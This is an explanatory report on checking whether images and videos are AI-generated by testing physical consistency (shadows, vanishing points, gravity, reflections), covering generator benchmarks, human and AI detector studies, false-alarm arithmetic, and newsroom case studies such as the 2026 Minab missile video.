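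| Seedance 2.0 | August 2026 | 1.8 | *GAUGE* |
| Genie 3 | August 2026 | −0.05 | *GAUGE* |
| PhyWorld | September 2026 | 3.4 | Arriaga Santana and colleagues |
| Cosmos-3 | September 2026 | 8.1 | Arriaga Santana and colleagues |
| Real objects | | 9.8 | |

The studies used different scenes and different ways of timing the fall, so the table does not show a trend. Cosmos-3's average seems close to the real value, but the standard deviation was 11.9, which is larger than the average. Some objects fell far too fast and others far too slowly. This spread matters more than the average to an examiner who has only one clip.

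### Other physical tests of video

Clips can also break laws other than gravity. *Principia* (2026) tests relationships that hold whatever the scale of the scene, such as those in pendulums, springs and bouncing balls. In September 2026, all six video generators it tested, including Veo 3.1 and Wan2.2, scored around 0.8 on VBench, a benchmark of visual quality, but below 0.5 on physics.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), from October, includes several tests that a forensic examiner would recognise: whether reflections leave a mirror at the correct angle, whether lines from shadows meet at one light, and whether marks on a moving rod keep their cross-ratio. For four marks A, B, C and D on a straight rod, the cross-ratio is

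(AC ÷ BC) ÷ (AD ÷ BD)

and it stays the same from every viewpoint. For evenly spaced marks it is 1.33. If the rod recedes from the camera, the marks might appear at 0, 200, 300 and 360 pixels along the line, which gives (300 ÷ 100) ÷ (360 ÷ 160), again 1.33. An examiner could apply the same formula to evenly spaced fence posts in a photograph. Across 40 tasks, eight video models did better at keeping their clips steady over time than at passing such physical tests.

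*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from October, provides the widest comparison of recent generators. Six generators each made ten-second clips from 600 prompts. Specialised vision models measured the position, size and speed of the objects, and a program checked these measurements against physical laws. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the generators when they worked from text alone.

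| Generator | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Geometry | Materials and light | Motion | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 65 | 63 | 51 | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Wan2.2 | 73 | 68 | 49 | 18 | 53 | 21 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88 | 55 | 53 | 31 | 52 | 25 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 92 | 68 | 52 | 47 | 56 | 30 |

Seedance 2.5 follows prompts far better than Wan2.1, but its geometry and motion scores are almost the same. Among the physical scores, the one for materials and light improved most, although it also covers heat, magnetism and melting. Giving a generator a starting picture did not reliably help. With one, MiniMax H3's geometry score fell from 53 to 49 and its mechanics score from 25 to 20.

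The researchers chose the thresholds that turn measurements into scores, so a mechanics score of 30 does not mean that 30% of clips were correct. The main comparison also contains no genuine videos, which would lose some points to measurement errors. But the scores do track human judgment, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the physical categories. When Chen and colleagues asked a vision-language model to grade the same physical properties directly, it gave full marks 74% of the time, and its grades correlated with people's at only 0.14. Benchmarks that use such a model as a judge may therefore overstate how much physics generators have learned. *PhysQ2QBench* (November 2026) also uses physical laws to set numerical targets for its tests.

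Some errors become apparent only in longer clips. In *WorldRoamBench*, Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten interactive world models, which generate video continuously as a user steers through a scene with a keyboard. The clips lasted 10 to 60 seconds. Some models let the user walk through solid obstacles, and most redrew a place differently when the user came back to it. The ability to keep a place consistent declined faster than anything else as the clips grew longer. An examiner can run the same check on a long take in which the camera turns away from a building and back, since a real building will have the same windows both times.

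### Building the geometry in

Even if a generator has not learned geometry from pictures, developers can correct its images afterwards, constrain it during generation, or have other software calculate the geometry.

*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) lets a user repair the vanishing points of a generated street scene. The user marks the correct vanishing point, the faulty outline of a building and the outline it should have, in as few as five taps. The program then repaints only the strip between the two outlines. The underlying model learned from 50,024 street images of London with known vanishing points, and its training penalised edges that did not point towards them correctly.

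The team measured how often the vanishing point that a detection program found was within 3 degrees of the one the user wanted. In December 2025, the repairs raised this share from 61% to 73% for images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 70% to 77% for FLUX.1-dev and from 76% to 89% for PixArt-α. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 3 degrees near the centre of the picture is 52 pixels, so an image can count as repaired and still fail a careful check. The method corrects only buildings, so any errors in the original's kerb and road markings remain.

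*VSDiffusion* (Li and Zhang, 2026) adds a shadow to an object that has been pasted into a photograph without one. The program first predicts roughly where the shadow should fall, then estimates the scene's lighting and depth from the picture and uses both to guide the generator as it paints the shadow. In tests from March 2026, the error within the true shadow area fell from 0.423 for the best earlier method to 0.360 when other shadows in the scene could serve as a guide, but only from 0.384 to 0.373 when there were none. The error is in effect the share of the true shadow that the program fails to cover, so more than a third was still missing in both cases. The images were only 256 pixels wide. The method doesn't force the lines from shadow to object to pass through a single light point, so the hand-drawn test could still catch its mistakes.

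A 3D renderer avoids the problem by calculating every shadow and edge from a model of the scene. A generator can then add realistic surfaces. *VideoCoCo* (July 2026) automates this process for video. It writes a program for Blender, a free 3D graphics package, renders a draft and has a trained video-editing model refine it. The shadows in the draft fit the lights exactly, but the editing model may still move an edge or repaint a shadow, and *VideoCoCo*'s benchmarks do not measure these changes. One of them uses GPT-4o to judge whether the clip looks physically plausible.

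Conventional graphics could already produce correct shadows, but the results took skill to make and often looked artificial. A hybrid takes less skill and can look more like a photograph. If the editor preserves the draft's geometry, an examiner who checks the shadows, reflections and vanishing points will find nothing wrong.

Training can also make generated motion more realistic. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained Wan 5B on 100 rendered clips to strengthen its gravity. Blocks in its videos then also slid down slopes more realistically, although the training clips contained no slopes. *PhysEditWorld* (June 2026) trained Wan2.2 to respond to a requested strength of gravity. Before training, the model produced almost no acceleration at a quarter, three quarters or ten times normal gravity. Afterwards, acceleration rose with the requested gravity in the one scene for which the paper gives detailed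 measurements.

### Two forecasts

One forecast is that the errors will last. Generators learn what pictures look like, and viewers rarely notice a shadow that points slightly the wrong way, so developers have little commercial reason to get projection exactly right. *Shedding Light* supports this forecast most directly, because it found no clear improvement in the direction of light over four years of new models. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers may be training for attractive pictures rather than accurate ones. The forecast also fits the geometry scores in *PVBench*, which stayed flat, and the finding that larger models did no better on gravity. Fukiage found that image models whose reactions to lighting errors were closest to people's tended to rank higher in public votes (a rank correlation of 0.83 across 11 models). Competition for votes may therefore favour generators that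 avoid only the errors people notice.

The opposing forecast is that scale, reasoning before drawing and 3D guidance will remove the errors. Larger models are more sensitive to wrong reflections, which supports the argument from scale. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (June 2026) also supports it, describing recent generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3 as markedly more capable than those in an earlier physics benchmark.

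The evidence for reasoning comes from *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), a benchmark of difficult image prompts. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 under strict marking. It scored 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol first worked through each prompt and rewrote it. Nano Banana Pro, the best commercial image model without such help, scored 23.9. Using a smaller model to rewrite the prompts made almost no difference. These scores cover nine abilities, including spelling, counting and physical consistency, so they don't show that the shadows improved. Even a rewritten prompt that places the sun on the left can't specify where every line must cross.

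3D guidance and targeted training have the strongest evidence for improving physical accuracy. *ControlVP* improved vanishing points in images from all three generators tested, and a small amount of training on rendered falls more than tripled the gravity in one generator's output. So far, physical accuracy has improved most when researchers targeted a particular error, and much less as a by-product of larger models or better-looking pictures.

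The commercial reasons to expect physical errors to persist are also weakening. Companies want to use video generators to train robots and self-driving cars, and a ball that falls at a fifth of the right speed is a defect for that purpose. Mechanics and 3D consistency are likely to improve first. Training robots depends less on shadows that are accurate to within a degree or correct reflections in shop windows, so errors in shadows and reflections may last longer in ordinary output.

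Benchmarks also understate what a determined forger can achieve, because they score typical outputs and a forger can choose the best of many. In September 2026, Veo 3.1 had a measured 27% chance of generating a correctly timed fall. If attempts are independent, ten of them give a 96% chance of at least one that would pass. But the forger has to know which check to expect and measure the clips beforehand, and each additional check makes a suitable clip harder to find.

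## Can the checks be automated? Tests of people and AI models

Generators still make physical errors, but an error exposes a fake only if a person or a program finds it. Researchers have tested how well both can find these errors.

### What people notice

Farid and Bravo (2010) showed viewers computer-generated scenes of simple geometric shapes, some with impossible shadows. Viewers identified nearly all the tampered scenes when the shadows ran in opposite directions. They did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room, according to Nightingale, Wade and Watson's *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017). As an everyday example, Farid says that most people can quickly tell that the sun is to the right of a scene but are inaccurate when they try to place it exactly, even though the picture contains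 enough information to do so.

*Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven online experiments with realistic computer-generated city scenes. In the first, 102 people each judged the shadow of one lamppost in four scenes. In two of the scenes, the researchers had replaced the shadow with one from a version in which the light was 800 metres to the left or right. People caught 46% of the wrong shadows but also rejected 25% of the correct ones. When such a viewer calls a shadow wrong, the odds that it is wrong therefore rise by a factor of only 1.8 (0.46 ÷ 0.25).

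People also had trouble putting a shadow where it belonged. When they could rotate it around the base of the lamppost, they placed it within 10 degrees of the correct position 51% of the time. In another experiment, 114 people scrolled through 11 versions of each scene and chose the correct one 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

Three experiments tested the reflection of a street sign in a shop front. The table shows how far the vanishing point of the reflections was from the centre of the 960-pixel-wide picture, and how far the wrong reflections were out of line with that point.

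| People | Distance to vanishing point | Average error in wrong reflections | Correct reflections accepted | Wrong reflections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 1,386 pixels | 1° | 42% | 58% |
| 120 | 660 pixels | 2.4° | 68% | 55% |
| 97 | 660 pixels | 3.5° | 72% | 75% |

With the smallest error, people were right half the time, the same as guessing.

These conditions were easier than real ones. The researchers pointed out the object to judge, half the scenes contained an error, and people spent an average of 17 to 57 seconds on each picture, depending on the experiment. In the 2017 study, which used real photographs, people recognised about 60% of the images with altered shadows as fake. They could say what was wrong less than 40% of the time, Live Science's *Duped by Photoshop* reports.

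### Why drawing lines helps

To recognise an object in any light, the visual system has to ignore much of the light's effect. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that it processes shadows and reflections early and then discards them, so people have little chance to learn what correct ones look like.

The viewers also don't seem to have extended lines mentally. They were more likely to catch a wrong shadow when it was rotated further from its correct position in the picture, but how far its line missed the light point made no difference. A light point or vanishing point outside the frame is hard to imagine accurately, especially when it depends on several lines.

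A drawn line makes a small error in angle much easier to see. If a line is 3 degrees off and the light point is 700 pixels away, the line misses it by 37 pixels. The 1-degree error in the hardest reflection test would make a line miss the vanishing point by about 24 pixels. That margin is narrower than it seems. If the marks on the sign and its reflection were 200 pixels apart, misplacing one by 2 pixels would shift the line by 14 pixels there.

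Nobody in these experiments drew lines, so the experiments do not measure how much drawing helps. The best evidence of its benefit is still Kee and colleagues' small trial with five newcomers. Drawing cannot solve the problem of blurred shadows, where it is unclear which points to connect.

Software can automate part of the work. Benefunder's *Using geometric content analysis to detect doctored photos* describes a program that helps people apply Kee and colleagues' method. Once the user has marked a few shadows, the program can show where the light could be and draw a wedge towards that region from any point the user selects. The user can then look for an object that doesn't fit. A person still has to match shadows to objects, so full automation requires a program that can do this matching.

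### Vision-language models and shadows

Vision-language models can recognise objects and answer questions about them, which might make them suited to this task. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models and two commercial ones on 458 scenes made from real photographs. For the hardest task, they mirrored an object and its shadow but left the background unchanged, so the shadow no longer matched the light in the scene. They then showed the models the correct and mirrored versions side by side and asked which was physically correct. The table gives results from June 2026.

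| Task | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a visible shadow points left or right | 50% | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| Say where a removed shadow should fall (left, down or right) | 33% | 46% | 51% | 86% |
| Choose the version with the correct shadow | 50% | 54% | 63% | 91% |

None of the open models scored above 56% on the last task, and asking them to reason step by step did not help. They can usually identify which way a shadow points, but they rarely relate that direction to the rest of the scene, as a physical consistency check requires.

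People did much better here than in Nightingale and colleagues' experiments, probably because mirroring can make a shadow point in the opposite direction. Farid and Bravo's viewers also caught errors that large. The human scores come from only three master's students, who each judged 80 scenes per task.

Morita and colleagues improved the vision-language model's answers by having an image generator draw the missing shadow and then asking the model to identify the shadow's direction. This is a risky basis for a forensic check because, if a forger used the same generator, the suspect and reference shadows could contain the same mistake.

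AI models also struggle with checks that don't involve shadows. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people picked out the object that did not fit the scene's geometry in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the type of scene. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14% to 24%, compared with about 8% for guessing.

### Training models to find violations

Would training on examples solve the problem? Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, tested this in October 2026 with 5,500 rendered images of simple objects in a room. The images form 500 families, each with one correct image and ten that contain a single violation:

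- a shadow that points the wrong way, is missing, does not match the object's shading, or lacks the dark line where the object touches the floor
- a reflection that is missing, is at the wrong angle or shows the wrong object
- a misplaced specular highlight
- a floating object
- an object that hides something in front of it

The researchers trained three open vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B) on 300 of the families. The models' task was to classify an image as physically consistent or not, name any violation, draw a box around it and explain it.

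Before training, LLaVA flagged 98% of the correct images as faulty. After training, the three models caught more than 99% of the violations in new scenes but also flagged 14% to 17% of the correct images. Their overall accuracy of about 98% is misleading because the test contained ten faulty images for every correct one, so a program that flagged everything would have been 91% accurate.

To find out what the models had learned, Esfahani and colleagues also varied how they made the violations. For example, they can make a shadow point the wrong way by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering. A model that has learned how shadows work should recognise both, even if it trained on only one. The table shows LLaVA's scores out of 100. The scores for detecting and naming violations take into account both misses and false alarms. The score for locating them measures how much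 the model's box overlaps the correct one, and the last column gives the share of explanations that were correct.

| Test images | Detecting | Naming | Locating | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 95 | 64 | 61 | 77 |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 87 | 52 | 51 | 68 |
| Violations made by a new method | 78 | 41 | 42 | 59 |
| People, on new scenes | 96 | 82 | 74 | 91 |

LLaVA's scores fell most when the editing method changed, even though the researchers had matched the size of the violations. The model had therefore partly learned to recognise traces of the editing, such as a faint edge around a pasted shadow. It had also learned something more general, since its scores stayed above the level of guessing.

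An earlier pilot test had similar results. LLaVA correctly identified 99% of floating objects but only 12% of shadows with the wrong direction, and it never correctly identified a mismatch between shadow and shading. Its scores imply that it almost never labelled a faulty image as correct, so it could tell that something had changed even when it misidentified the fault. Some confusion between the two shadow faults was inevitable, because a shadow with the wrong direction also tends not to match the shading.

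The models did worse on real edited photographs. LLaVA's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 23%, and by 35% after further training on such photographs. Esfahani and colleagues warn against treating a flag as proof that an image is fake, and recommend their system for testing editing software and datasets.

### Giving a model forensic tools

Another approach is to let a model call specialised programs. Cao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ClueAegis*, built a detector around Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model, that works in three steps:

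1. The model looks at the image and selects one of 12 "skills", which include lighting, shadows, anatomy, text and pixel patterns.
2. The system runs a tool for that skill. For shadows, the tool outlines objects and the shadows they cast. For lighting, it detects straight lines. For local flaws, a segmentation program divides the picture into separate regions.
3. The model compares the tool's output with the original image, works through a checklist and answers real or fake.

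In May 2026 the system was 99.0% accurate on the researchers' own benchmark and 98.0% accurate on AIGI-Now, a collection of images from recent generators. It scored 99.7% on the benchmark's shadow images, but it may not have measured any shadows. CNNSpot, an ordinary pixel-based classifier trained on the same data, scored 93.0% on those images, so they contain signs of their origin other than shadows.

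The labels are also uncertain. They came from a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which classified each fake by the skill that could expose it. Morita and colleagues did not test that model, but they tested three smaller versions of Qwen3-VL, which scored between 50% and 53% at choosing the correct shadow. If the larger version has the same weakness, many of the images labelled as shadow errors may have correct shadows.

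Most of ClueAegis's accuracy comes from training on labelled images. The untrained model was 57.8% accurate, and adding the skills raised this only to 60.0%. Training raised it to 89.8% without the skills and 96.4% with them, and a final round of reinforcement learning brought the latter to 97.5%. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the skills help a trained model because of the tools' measurements or because of how the skills divide up the task. Heavy blurring cut accuracy on their benchmark from 99.0% to 86.3%. A test based on shadow lines should tolerate blur better, as long as the examiner can still match the points.

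The published checklist for lighting prompts the model to check whether shadows and geometry fit "a coherent light source". The model's answer is based on the picture's appearance, and no step calculates a light point. To calculate one, a system would have to match points on each shadow to points on the object, allow for uncertainty and solve for the light. The shadow tool's outlines are a useful start, but an outline of a tree and its shadow does not show which branch cast which patch of shade.

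### A measurement or a plausible story

Other people can check a measured violation. If a shadow line misses the light point, anyone with the picture can redraw the line and dispute a particular mark. They can't do this with a general remark like "the lighting looks inconsistent", which a language model can write about any image.

*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) found that two detectors, FakeVLM and FakeReasoning, often gave vague reasons for their verdicts, such as "inconsistent light source". A third, LEGION, described at least one flaw in every image, including the real ones, because its training data contained only fakes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues warn in *AIGI-Holmes* (2025) that models trained on sample explanations may copy the wording without understanding the error.

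In February 2026, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues tested how well AI models could identify fake images and explain their verdicts. Their paper, *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, used 1,000 real images and 1,000 generated or edited ones. For 424 of the fakes, annotators drew boxes around the flaws and described them. Qwen3-VL-235B performed best, giving the right verdict for 74.5% of the images and receiving the highest rating for its explanations, 3.59 out of 5. The models often blamed lighting or colour when the real flaw was in the geometry or texture.

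The ratings came from another model that the researchers had trained to judge explanations. Common measures of text quality were little use because they compare the wording with a human explanation and don't check whether a described flaw is in the picture. When choosing the better of two explanations, the model matched people's choices in up to 98.9% of cases. But its training used explanations that had been deliberately made worse with a language model, and it receives the correct verdict along with the image. An examiner doesn't have that verdict.

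An explanation can also describe a real flaw that had no influence on the verdict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EviDet*, therefore distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and argue that Kuckreja and colleagues mainly measured plausibility. Their detector scores each patch of an image for its contribution to the verdict. During training, the program hides the high-scoring patches to check that the verdict weakens, then keeps only those patches to check that the verdict holds. The language model receives the patch scores when it writes the explanation.

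This reduced a measure of invented flaws from 0.73 to 0.54, which is still high. The scores also depend on how much the finest detail in an image changes when the program shrinks the image and enlarges it again. If those changes led to a verdict of "fake", an explanation about shadows would not give the real reason for the verdict, even if the shadows were wrong.

Lower error rates may reflect more lenient scoring. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports reasoning errors in fewer than 5% of images and more than 10% of videos, but an answer counted as correct if at least one of its reasons was valid. The most common error for images was describing flaws that were not there, so an examiner who repeated all the reasons in public would also repeat any invented flaws.

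### What happens when fakes are rare

Even a check that makes real measurements produces many false alarms when most of the material is genuine. ImageGuard, which tests captions against the sun's position, caught 91.5% of false claims and wrongly flagged 7.5% of true ones. The share of flags that are correct is

p d ÷ (p d + (1 − p) a)

where p is the share of items that are false, d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate. The table applies ImageGuard's rates to 10,000 items that all have a usable shadow.

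| Share of items that are false | False items flagged | True items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 749 | 1% |
| 1% | 92 | 743 | 11% |
| 10% | 915 | 675 | 58% |
| 50% | 4,575 | 375 | 92% |

The same check is useful to an examiner when about half the cases are false, but unreliable for automatically screening everything people upload. If 1% of items were false, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 7.5% to 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. The trained models in Esfahani and colleagues' test would do worse than ImageGuard, because they flagged about 15% of correct images. At that rate, only about 6% of flags would be correct even if the models caught every violation.

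An imperfect screen can still save work if a person reviews what it flags. In the 1% case, it reduces 10,000 items to about 834. Kee and colleagues' newcomers needed 30 minutes per photograph, and at that rate the flagged items would take 417 hours to review, compared with 5,000 for the full set. That is still too slow for a newsroom on a deadline, and the reviewer would not see the eight or nine false items that the screen missed.

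### Items that a check cannot cover

These figures hold only if every item has a usable shadow, and many don't. Which checks can be used depends on the scene. A sunny street has shadows and parallel edges but may have no audible mains hum. An office may have hum and many straight edges, but several ceiling lights blur its shadows together. A close-up of a face against a plain wall may have only the highlights in the eyes to check.

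An automated check therefore needs a third answer, besides pass and fail, for cases it cannot test. Xu and colleagues use a vision-language model to grade reflections in generated video, and they instruct it to answer "N/A" when the reflecting surface is out of view. Without that option, the model might mark a missing reflection as a wrong one. A system should report these cases separately, because readers may mistake "no violation found" for a pass when the picture contained nothing to test.

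Coverage may also be lower for fakes than for genuine recordings. A forger who knows about shadow checks can choose an overcast scene, and one who knows about hum can add music to mask it. Researchers who measure coverage on holiday photographs may therefore overestimate how many fakes a check can be used on.

### Combining checks

Using several checks together can cover more scenes and provide stronger evidence, but the result depends on how the system combines them. A system that flags any item failing at least one of five independent checks, each with a 7.5% false alarm rate, will flag 32% of genuine items. Requiring an item to fail two checks reduces false alarms. Two independent checks with ImageGuard's rates would both flag 84% of false items and only 0.56% of genuine ones. If 1% of items were false, 60% of these double flags would be correct, compared with 11% of flags from a single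 check.

Two checks are independent here if a genuine item that fails one is no more likely than other genuine items to fail the other. Checks that share an assumption may not be independent. Suppose that 5% of genuine photographs show sloping ground, which makes both checks fail, and that the remaining false alarms are independent. Each check still has a false alarm rate of 7.5%, but both now flag about 5.1% of genuine photographs. The share of photographs flagged by both checks that are actually fabricated falls from 60% to 14%, hardly better than with one check.

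Many of the physical checks share assumptions in this way:

- Tests of shadow lines, vanishing points and flat mirrors all assume a pinhole picture, so a panorama can fail all three.
- Comparisons with the sun, the weather and the power grid all use the claimed time. A phone clock that is an hour slow can make a genuine recording fail more than one of them.
- Measurements of falling objects, flickering lights and pulse all depend on the frame rate.
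- Detectors trained on the same images can learn the same irrelevant differences between the real and fake sets.

Checks of shadow lines and mains hum make a better pair because they rely on different sensors and physics, so a badly marked shadow does not affect the hum result. An examiner can also reduce shared errors by having two people mark the picture separately, though this does not help if both make the same wrong assumption about the scene.

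Passes can be correlated too. Suppose passing any one of three checks divides the odds of fabrication by five. If the checks were independent, passing all three would divide the odds by 125. But a forger who builds the whole scene in 3D software gets the shadows, reflections and vanishing points right at once, so for that kind of fake the second and third passes add almost no evidence to the first.

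## Case reports from newsrooms and forensic examiners

Newsrooms and forensic examiners often assess disputed recordings under deadline, and they rarely depend on a single check. Their published accounts give some idea of how much physical checks contribute to their conclusions, alongside other evidence.

### The missile video from Minab

On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). On 7 March, President Trump said Iran was responsible. The next day Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, posted a seven-second video of a missile coming down near the school.

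The clip warranted doubt because it came from one side in the war, the picture was poor, and AI-generated videos of the same war were already circulating. It was also politically important because eight munitions experts identified the missile as an apparent Tomahawk, according to The Washington Post's *Video appears to show U.S. Tomahawk hit naval base near Iranian school* (2026), and the United States was the only country in the fighting known to have Tomahawks.

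Investigators began with the location, which Bellingcat was the first to work out. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* then confirmed that the camera had stood in a housing development under construction across the street from the compound. The Washington Post compared the video with Google's maps and satellite pictures and recognised the sign and gate of a clinic next to the school, and a small tower at the corner of the neighbouring naval base. NPR considered the clip authentic partly because AI-generated videos of the war typically lacked such details unless they showed a famous landmark.

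The matching landmarks make it unlikely that the whole scene was invented, but someone could have added a missile to genuine footage of the street. To check for this, Hany Farid plotted the missile's path and found that it was straight. The Washington Post explains that a straight path would be hard to fake because the camera moves between frames.

An object flying in a straight line follows a straight line in a pinhole camera's image, as long as the camera stays still. A shaking camera shifts the missile and the background together, so the examiner has to subtract the background's movement. The newspaper did not publish Farid's measurements, so the table uses invented pixel positions to show how such a test works.

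| Frame | Missile | Tower in the background | Missile relative to tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 400) | (600, 200) | (−500, 200) |
| 2 | (290, 352) | (590, 202) | (−300, 150) |
| 3 | (520, 316) | (620, 216) | (−100, 100) |
| 4 | (685, 241) | (585, 191) | (100, 50) |

The missile's path across the screen is crooked, with slopes of −0.25, −0.16 and −0.45 between frames, but its slope relative to the tower is −0.25 every time. If a careless forger had drawn the missile along a straight line on the screen, its path relative to the tower would have wobbled with every shake of the camera.

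This subtraction works if the camera only turns slightly. If the person filming also walks, the examiner needs a landmark about as far away as the missile.

A straight path is still only moderate evidence that the video is authentic. Visual-effects software can track a camera's movements and attach a missile to the scene, and The Washington Post gives no figure for how often generated missiles fly straight. A bend would not have proved fabrication, because operators can redirect a Tomahawk in flight.

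Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, found no traces of AI generation in the clip. The missile's shape and the size of the explosion were consistent with a Tomahawk, and satellite pictures showed damage at at least 11 sites in the area. The Washington Post reported that the video did not appear to be manipulated or fabricated.

All this took about a day. Mehr posted the clip on 8 March, and the Boston station GBH (2026) carried NPR's report confirming the location the same day. The Washington Post published the forensic results on 9 March, nine days after the strike. By then the American president had already blamed Iran.

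Passing any one check proved little, but passing all of them made it unlikely that the street was wholly generated or that the missile was crudely inserted. Iran's foreign ministry later released a second video that supported the verdict by showing the same impact from another direction. It came from the same government, so it was not independent evidence, but faking both videos would have required making the missile, buildings and smoke consistent from both positions.

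### What the shadows added

Mehr captioned the clip as the moment when the attackers "struck #Minab school". Taken literally, the caption was wrong. The camera angle suggested a hit on the base beside the school, and grey smoke was already rising from the school's direction when the video began. NPR concluded that the strike in the clip came shortly after the one on the school.

Shadows later showed that the interval was longer. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* examined two videos that the foreign ministry released. The first, filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds, one of them in the area immediately around the school. Bellingcat compared the direction of the shadows with SunCalc and estimated that it was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30. The same method put Mehr's clip between 13:30 and 14:30.

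Standard solar formulas put the sun over Minab 10 to 33 degrees east of south during the first period and 37 to 53 degrees west of south during the second. The shadows must therefore have turned by at least 47 degrees, too much for a small measurement error to explain. Bellingcat says only that the strikes were at least an hour apart, but its estimates imply at least two.

The shadows in footage of the smouldering school were consistent with filming at around the time of the first video. Bellingcat concluded that the school was hit in the first wave of strikes and that Mehr's clip shows a second wave.

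The clip is therefore genuine but misattributed, because the event in its caption had happened hours earlier. Landmarks showed that the target was wrong, and shadows showed that the time was too. The sun was similarly inconsistent with the caption in the Baoding explosion video, described earlier.

Even with evidence from the sun, Bellingcat could not tell from the first video whether the missile hit the school or another damaged building about 100 metres away. The second video contained annotations, pauses and a few frames in the wrong order, so an automatic motion test might have flagged it as fake, although the strikes it shows are real.

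### Checks that misled or settled nothing

On 19 March 2026, Iranian state media released a thermal video that appeared to show a weapon exploding next to an American F-35 fighter. US Central Command had just confirmed, without giving a reason, that an F-35 had made an emergency landing after a mission over Iran.

FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, found several apparent violations of physics. The whole aircraft glowed almost evenly, although the exhaust nozzle and the front edges of the wings should be hotter than the rest. The explosion spread in nearly perfect rings, and the camera followed the aircraft without shaking while the flash washed out the picture. An explosives specialist told FlightGlobal that these features were suspicious, but that a poor Iranian-made thermal camera could explain them.

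FlightGlobal compared the Iranian video with thermal footage of an F-35 that the camera maker Teledyne FLIR had filmed at an air show with a far better sensor. That footage shows how an F-35 should look through a good camera, but to interpret the Iranian video, an examiner would need to know how the aircraft looks through the camera that recorded it, and nobody outside Iran had that camera.

FlightGlobal also gave still frames to two versions of Anthropic's Claude and to Google's Gemini 3. Claude's verdict was "likely inauthentic", and Gemini's was "almost certainly propaganda-tier fabrication". Their reasons closely matched those of the human analysts, but this was not independent confirmation, because everyone was comparing the video with what a good camera records. A bad camera could have misled them all. The models' verdicts were also more confident than the specialist's. FlightGlobal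 could not rule out that the hit was real but the video fabricated, that the whole encounter was invented, or that the recording was genuine but came from a bad camera.

After the 2023 explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, several newsrooms and independent groups analysed the same videos and reached conflicting conclusions, and some later published corrections. Malachy Browne, a co-founder of The New York Times' visual investigations team, calls the episode "disappointing" in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*. He says part of the problem is that copies of a video can have altered frame rates, and an investigator without the original can miss a detonation. For example, a copy that keeps every other frame has an even chance of losing a flash that appears in only one frame of the original.

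Visible glitches can mislead even more easily. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza, was raising money online for food when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English text on his blanket was garbled. Alimardani and Rigot explain that such misspellings are common on mass-produced textiles, where the letters are only decoration. The accusers didn't consider how often garbled text appears in genuine pictures.

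When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph from Minab of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. As with the photograph of Kamala Harris's crowd, an expert check was useful mainly for answering a false accusation.

### What everyday fact-checks rely on

Most disputed pictures are not analyzed as thoroughly as the Minab clip was. The table lists seven cases from 2026 reports and other recent fact-checks, with the main evidence in each.

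| Recording | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mehr's missile clip from Minab | Genuine | Landmarks, the missile's path, a search for AI traces |
| Foreign ministry videos from Minab | Genuine, with some editing | Sightlines, satellite pictures, shadows |
| F-35 thermal video | Undecided | Heat pattern, shape of the explosion, steady tracking |
| Photographs said to show Nicolás Maduro's capture | Undecided, not published | Odd aircraft windows, clothing, unknown source |
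| Explosion in a room with a map board and monitors | AI-generated | Warping and other visible glitches |
| "Missiles hitting an Israeli nuclear site" | Misattributed | Older footage from Ukraine |
| "Iranian missile hitting a US jet" | Video-game footage | The original game |

The last two cases did not require physical consistency checks. *How the experts figure out what's real in the age of deepfakes* (Weatherbed, 2026) uses the supposed Israeli explosion to show why investigators search for earlier copies. The footage came from a Ukrainian ammunition depot in 2017. The jet clip had 70 million views, according to *How to Spot Fakes in Iran War Videos* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

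Finding another version of a picture has long been one of the quickest ways to expose a fake. In 2008 the news agency Agence France-Presse obtained a photograph of four Iranian missiles taking off. Scientific American's *Is That Iranian Missile Photo a Fake?* describes how the Associated Press then released an otherwise identical picture that clearly showed a vehicle on the ground in place of the fourth missile.

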